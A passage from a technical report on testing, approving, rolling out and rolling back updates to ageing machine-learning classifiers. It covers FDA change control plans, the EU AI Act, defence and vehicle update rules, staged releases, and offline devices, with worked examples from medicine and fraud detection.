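| Calibration | Wrong probabilities or a wrong threshold | Very little, if recent labels are available |
| Silent run beside the old model | Technical faults and unexpected numbers of alarms | The length of the run |

The newest data are valuable for both training and testing. If the team holds back the latest 30 days for the test, the training data end 30 days earlier. The team can instead hold back a random fifth of the cases from those days, keeping closely related cases, such as scans of the same patient, together in either the training set or the test set. The training data then stay recent, but the test will be somewhat too easy.

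Every update should include a run of the old critical cases, which takes minutes or hours. A suitable limit might be two negative flips among 200 cases, with an expert reviewing each flip. If the definition of a class has changed, the expert may find that the new answer is correct. Developers should not adjust the model repeatedly until it passes, because it may then improve on these cases but not on similar ones. Hiding part of the collection from developers reduces this risk.

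Testing subgroups takes longer because each has fewer cases. If a hospital has only 50 positive cases from a new scanner and the model finds 90% of them, the margin of error is about eight percentage points. Waiting for enough cases in every small group could delay an update for months. It is more practical to set strict limits for the few groups where failure would be most dangerous and monitor the others after release.

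To test the replacement against attacks, the team has to search for new attacks as well as rerun stored ones. Automated searches can run overnight, while skilled testers may need weeks, so it makes sense to rely on automated searches for routine updates and use skilled testers when the type of model or the training method changes.

Calibration, like precision, depends on how common each class is, so this test needs cases in their natural proportions. It can use the same labels as the test on the newest data.

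In a silent run, the replacement processes live cases while staff see only the old model's answers. Yousef and colleagues say this can test response time, data compatibility and performance on incoming cases, among other things. A silent run can't show how staff will react to the replacement.

The team can reduce labeling by having experts label only the cases on which the models disagree. With two classes, models that agree are both right or both wrong, so those cases don't affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose 500 cases arrive each day and the models disagree on 2% of them. After a week, experts have 70 cases to label instead of 3,500. If the new model is right on 45 of these and the old one on 25, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. A week of cases includes few rare ones, which is another reason to keep the collection of old cases.

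When true labels take weeks to arrive, an earlier outcome can stand in for the final one. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests checking a model of 30-day survival against survival after five days, which would shorten the wait by 25 days. The results of a silent run can unfairly favour the new model. If only the old model flags a patient and treatment prevents the event, the warning is counted as a false alarm. Nobody acts when only the new model flags a patient, so if the event follows, the prediction is counted as correct.

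The tests on stored data can run at the same time, so together they take as long as the slowest one. The silent run then adds its full length to the delay. In the earlier fraud example, the bank missed 0.8 more frauds a day for each day of model age, and the best retraining interval was 50 days. A seven-day silent run makes the model seven days older throughout those 50 days, so the bank misses about 280 more frauds, compared with 40 for a one-day run.

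Suppose one update in 20 has a fault that would let through 100 extra frauds a day for 14 days before somebody removed it. Preventing these faults would avoid an average of 70 frauds per update. A one-day run is then worthwhile if it catches most such faults, but a seven-day run is not. For a cancer detector that loses little accuracy in a month and could miss many tumours after a bad update, the same calculation would favour a much longer run. Even in medicine, though, a test can take too long. A randomised trial typically takes a year or more, and *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* warns that the model may be out of date before the trial ends.

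## Getting an update approved and into the field

A replacement that passes its acceptance tests often still needs approval from outside the team that built it, such as from a regulator or a risk committee. The reviewers may find a fault that the developers missed, but the old model stays in service during the review.

### What a review prevents and what it costs

Suppose a hospital group's cancer classifier has declined, and a sound replacement would find 2 more cancers a month. A three-month review then means about 6 more missed cancers. Suppose also that one update in 20 has a serious fault. A faulty update misses 10 more cancers a month than the old model for six months before anybody notices, and the review catches 80% of such faults. The review then prevents an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 60 = 2.4 missed cancers per update, which is less than it costs. In general, a review of length $D$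 is worthwhile if

$$D < \frac{q\,c\,H}{b}$$

where $q$ is the share of updates that are faulty, $c$ is the share of faults that the review catches, $H$ is the harm that a faulty update does before somebody removes it, and $b$ is the benefit that a sound update brings per month. In the example, the limit is 1.2 months, or about five weeks. If one update in five were faulty, it would be nearly five months.

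The case for strict review is that $q$ and $H$ can both be large. An update can reach every hospital at once, and its developers have an interest in passing it. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* raises the concern that an algorithm that keeps learning could diverge from the version the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed. The original evidence of safety would then describe a different program from the one in use.

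The case for faster release is that keeping the old model in use is risky too, because it is certain to make extra mistakes, while the new model only might have a fault. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, warns that without well-designed plans for updates, regulatory bottlenecks could make patients wait longer for improvements.

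The two sides disagree partly about $q$, which few operators have measured. Recall records are only weak evidence of its value. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study in which 43 of 903 FDA-authorised AI devices (4.8%) were recalled, but that is a share of devices, not updates, and some recalls have causes other than the classifier.

Better monitoring reduces $H$, which shortens the longest worthwhile review. If the hospitals in the example noticed a faulty update after one month instead of six, that review would shrink to six days. The FDA raised a similar trade-off in an August 2026 discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release and rely more on monitoring afterwards. The paper is not policy, as National Law Review's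 *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out, and comments are open until 19 October. Relying on monitoring is riskier for classifiers of rare diseases, because a fall in recall can take months to confirm.

### The predetermined change control plan

For AI medical devices, the FDA already has a way to move part of the review forward in time. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan together with a device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer may later make the changes listed in the plan without a new submission. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the agency issued in August 2025 to follow an edition of December 2024. A plan has three parts:

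1. **The description of modifications** lists each planned change and how often updates will come. It also specifies whether software or people will install them, and whether every device gets the same version.
2. **The modification protocol** sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, with pass marks fixed in advance.
3. **The impact assessment** covers the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

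*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarises the agency's hypothetical examples, two of which show where the boundary is.

| Device | The plan can cover | Outside the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms | A new predictive claim |
| Skin-lesion tool | More smartphones that meet the minimum camera specifications | Thermal imaging, or a version for patients to use themselves |

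*Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) treats slight adaptations of the intended use as acceptable. The FDA's text is stricter and requires every planned change to stay within the device's intended use, and generally within its indications, meaning the conditions and patients it is for. A manufacturer that retrains a device on more data from a particular patient group may add a claim about that group only if the original indications already included it.

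When a classifier's performance is declining, the most useful change a plan can permit is retraining on new data of the same kind from the same population. The plan can specify what triggers retraining, such as a set amount of new data or an observed drift. If the new model fails its acceptance criteria and the manufacturer can't trace the failure to a cause outside the plan, it must record the failure and keep the old version in place. A manufacturer that departs from the plan risks making the device illegal to sell. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new submission.

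Under the FDA's 2024 edition, testers compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version. The comparison with the original prevents small losses from accumulating. If each update were compared only with its predecessor and could lose one percentage point of recall, five updates could lose five points without failing a test. But the original device may have declined on current data. If its recall has dropped from 90% to 80%, a replacement with 79% would pass a test that allows a loss of two points. The protocol should therefore also include a fixed minimum.

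A plan can cut the deployment delay by about three months for each update that would otherwise need a 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA aims to decide on these submissions within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer's answers. About 94% of the AI devices on the FDA's list in December 2025 came through the 510(k) route, according to *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026). A plan does not shorten labelling, training, testing or installation.

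A plan helps least with unexpected events. A manufacturer writing one in 2018, for example, could hardly have listed COVID-19. A general clause about new data might have covered retraining on pandemic patients, but adding COVID-19 as a new finding would have needed a submission.

### How many devices have a plan

Of the 168 AI devices the FDA authorised in 2024, 28 (16.7%) had a plan, 15 of them in radiology, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 analysis in which a larger share of radiology AI devices, 44.9%, had received a new software version. The two figures cover different devices, but they suggest that many manufacturers update without a plan, either by filing a new submission or by making changes too small to need one.

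The number of plans does not show how many manufacturers have used theirs. One manufacturer that has used its plan makes Fibresolve, a program that helps to diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the developers retrained Fibresolve under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. The new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity (recall) and specificity as the original. The developers kept each patient's data in either the training set or the test set, and checked that performance in subgroups did not fall more than a set margin below the previous version's. This is a good model for other updates, but one case can't show how much time such plans generally save.

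A plan also depends on knowing how the device performs in hospitals. On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment, due by 1 December, on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use. It asked which measures hospitals and manufacturers track, where their data come from, which signals trigger a response, and how users' behaviour affects results. The request created no new duties, but it shows that, three years after Congress gave the plans a legal basis, the agency was still collecting basic information about how to tell when a device needs an update.

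### The EU's rules on updates

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include credit-scoring models and many medical devices. The credit category excludes programs that detect financial fraud, and the law does not apply to purely military systems. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

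Three sets of provisions affect ageing classifiers:

- **Article 15** requires suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in all three "throughout their lifecycle". Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Systems that keep learning must also limit feedback loops of the kind described earlier.
- **Article 72** requires providers to run a monitoring system after sale. They must collect and analyse data on performance for as long as the system is in use, following a written plan, and check that the system still complies.
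- **Articles 3(23) and 43(4)** require a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the law, after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose.

Under the EU AI Act, changes planned in advance can avoid a new assessment, much as they can under an American plan, if the provider defines them at the first assessment and includes them in the technical documentation. However, *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the law does not specify how detailed this description must be, so "We will retrain every six months on new scans" may or may not be enough. It also notes that the EU's separate law on medical devices has no exact equivalent of a substantial modification, so a manufacturer may have to judge one update by two different standards.

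Article 15 makes a provider responsible for a classifier whose performance declines, but the cost of a new assessment discourages the update that would correct it. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that paperwork and expense often lead manufacturers to sell devices with a model that never changes. The transition rules add to this incentive, because most systems already on the market when the duties begin will be covered only after a significant change in their design. Leaving an old model unchanged may therefore be the cheapest way to avoid those duties.

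The reform would add predetermined change control plans to the medical-device law. Its critics note that this would help only with changes a manufacturer can foresee when it applies. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) reports that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has posted guidance on such plans for software, which aims to bring national rules closer together.

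### Rules for weapons and vehicles

The US defence department's Directive 3000.09 (January 2023) requires testers to check that the critical safety features of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon still work if developers change it after its initial operational testing. Testers rerun earlier software tests (regression tests), using automated tools wherever feasible. They also look for new operating states, such as a new way for the weapon to move from searching to attacking, and test these further as needed. Senior officials may have to review the weapon again if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those they approved.

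A retrained classifier can pass a test of operating states and still be dangerous, because the weapon may search, track and fire in the same sequence as before but mistake more civilian vehicles for tanks. The regression tests therefore need labelled critical cases as well as a list of states. The directive covers only weapons, so it would normally not apply to a drone that only searches for mines.

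UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, governs software updates in road vehicles. It applies in the EU and Japan, among other places, but not in the United States. A manufacturer needs a certified system for managing updates. Before each release, it must identify the vehicles the update is for, confirm that the update is compatible with their last known configuration, and assess whether the update affects anything the authorities approved. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to them before release. For updates sent over the air, the vehicle must have enough power to finish the installation. If an update fails or stops halfway, the vehicle must restore the previous version or enter a safe state.

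That last safeguard is for broken installations. If a new pedestrian detector installs correctly but misses more cyclists, the vehicle won't restore the old one. Only testing before release or monitoring afterwards can reveal the problem.

### Releasing an update in stages

An approved update should go to a small group of users first, to limit the harm from faults that the reviewers missed. Before the first installation, the team should give the release a single version number that covers everything affecting its decisions: the weights, the threshold, the calibration, the processing of inputs and the software that runs the model. Otherwise someone might later restore the old weights but leave the new threshold in place. If the old model's threshold is 0.30 and the new one's is 0.60, the restored model would then flag none of the cases it scores between the two. The record for each version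 number should include the training cutoff, the test report, the name of the person who approved the release and the devices that have it.

The following schedule is for an invented service that handles 500 cases a day, 1% of them positive.

| Stage | Share of cases | Minimum time | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 10% | 7 days | The installation fails, inputs go missing, or false alarms are far above the level in the acceptance test |
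| Second group | 30% | 7 days | Any of these occurs, or the old model is right in clearly more of the cases on which the two disagree |
| Everyone | 100% | Until the next replacement | The service reaches one of its ordinary stop limits |

The first group handles about 50 cases a day. As calculated earlier, confirming that an error rate has doubled from 5% to 10% takes about 150 cases. For false alarms, these must be negative cases, so three days is enough if staff check alarms promptly. Missed cases require 150 positive cases, which take 300 days to collect at a rate of one every two days. A short first stage is therefore good for finding technical faults and large increases in alarms, but it provides almost no evidence about recall. The old critical cases in the acceptance test have to be used to check recall instead.

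The first group to receive the update should include every important type of equipment, since a trial at one hospital with new scanners can't reveal a fault that occurs only on older ones. The group also needs staff who will report problems and have the authority to stop the trial.

The old model can keep running silently beside the new one during the trial, so experts need to label only the cases where the two disagree. This is fairer than comparing the first group of sites with other sites, which may have different patients. However, staff now act on the new model's warnings, so the bias that favoured the new model in the silent run works against it.

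Staging an update adds to model age. In this schedule, 10% of cases get the new model immediately, 20% after a week and 70% after two weeks, for an average added delay of about 11 days. If the bank in the earlier example misses 0.8 more frauds a day for each day of model age, that is about 9 more missed frauds a day. A team can shorten the stages for an update that only changes a threshold and lengthen them for a new type of model.

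### Rolling back

If the new version reaches a stop limit, the operator can roll back to the previous one. The FDA's 2024 edition includes criteria for a rollback among the points that a manufacturer should consider for its plan. A workable procedure might run as follows:

1. Stop all further installations.
2. Restore the previous version as a complete set, including its threshold and input processing.
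3. Run stored inputs through it and check that the scores match the old log.
4. Tell users which version is active and when it changed.
5. List the decisions that the faulty version made, and have staff review those that they can still correct.
6. Set a date by which the restored model must be replaced or switched off.

Withdrawing a replacement brings back a model that the team had already judged too old, and that has aged further since. In the timeline at the start of the report, the replacement arrived on 6 November, when the old model was 250 days old. If the operator withdraws the replacement after 20 days, the restored model is 270 days old. A corrected version that needs another 40 days for training, checks and installation will arrive when the old model is 310 days old, well past the 250-day stop limit in the earlier example.

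The old model's surroundings may also have changed since it was replaced. If a hospital updated its imaging software along with the classifier, the old model may receive readings it can't process correctly. In computer security, attackers may have learned how to evade the old version, so returning to it would reopen a gap the update had closed.

The operator should therefore decide before the release what to do if the new version fails. The acceptance test already compares both models on the newest data, so it shows how well the old model performs now without further testing. If that performance is above the stop limit, a rollback is a reasonable temporary measure. If it is below, the operator needs one of the other options described earlier, such as narrowing the old model's use or switching the classifier off. Sometimes a small correction to the new version, such as a different threshold,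 is safer than using either model unchanged.

### Devices that are rarely connected

Rollback is much harder when a device is at sea or in a clinic with no reliable network. Suppose a device connects once every 60 days and installs whatever update is available. If that update is faulty, the order to remove it can't arrive for another 60 days, even if the operator discovers the fault the next morning.

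The operator can hold updates back from such devices until the staged release elsewhere is complete. With the two-week schedule above, this raises the average wait for an update from 30 days to 44, but the device receives a version that other sites have already tried. The delay is usually worthwhile if a faulty update could do serious harm, but not if the old model is failing badly or the connected sites are so different that their results are a poor guide to how the update will perform at the remote one.

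Some of the protection has to be on the device, which can store the previous version and a few hundred test inputs with their expected scores. If the scores are wrong after an installation, or the share of flagged cases leaves a set range, the device can restore the previous version without waiting for instructions. These checks catch damaged files and extreme behaviour, but they can't detect a moderate loss of recall. A sudden rise in alarms may also be real, for example when a drone enters a minefield, so the device should alert the crew before it switches versions in response.

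The device should also store its model's training cutoff and an age limit. Once the model passes the limit, the device can warn its users, refer more cases to them or stop giving answers, depending on which is safest. Stopping is reasonable for a screening program in a clinic with a doctor present, but it could be dangerous for a moving vehicle.

Planned contact with a device is often more useful than frequent contact. A navy can install a model suited to the destination before a drone leaves port, then send updates when the drone surfaces, as the US Navy does in Project AMMO. The team should also test updating to the newest version from every version still in use. A device that missed three updates may have input-processing software that doesn't work with the new model, and its crew should find this out in port rather than during the first survey.
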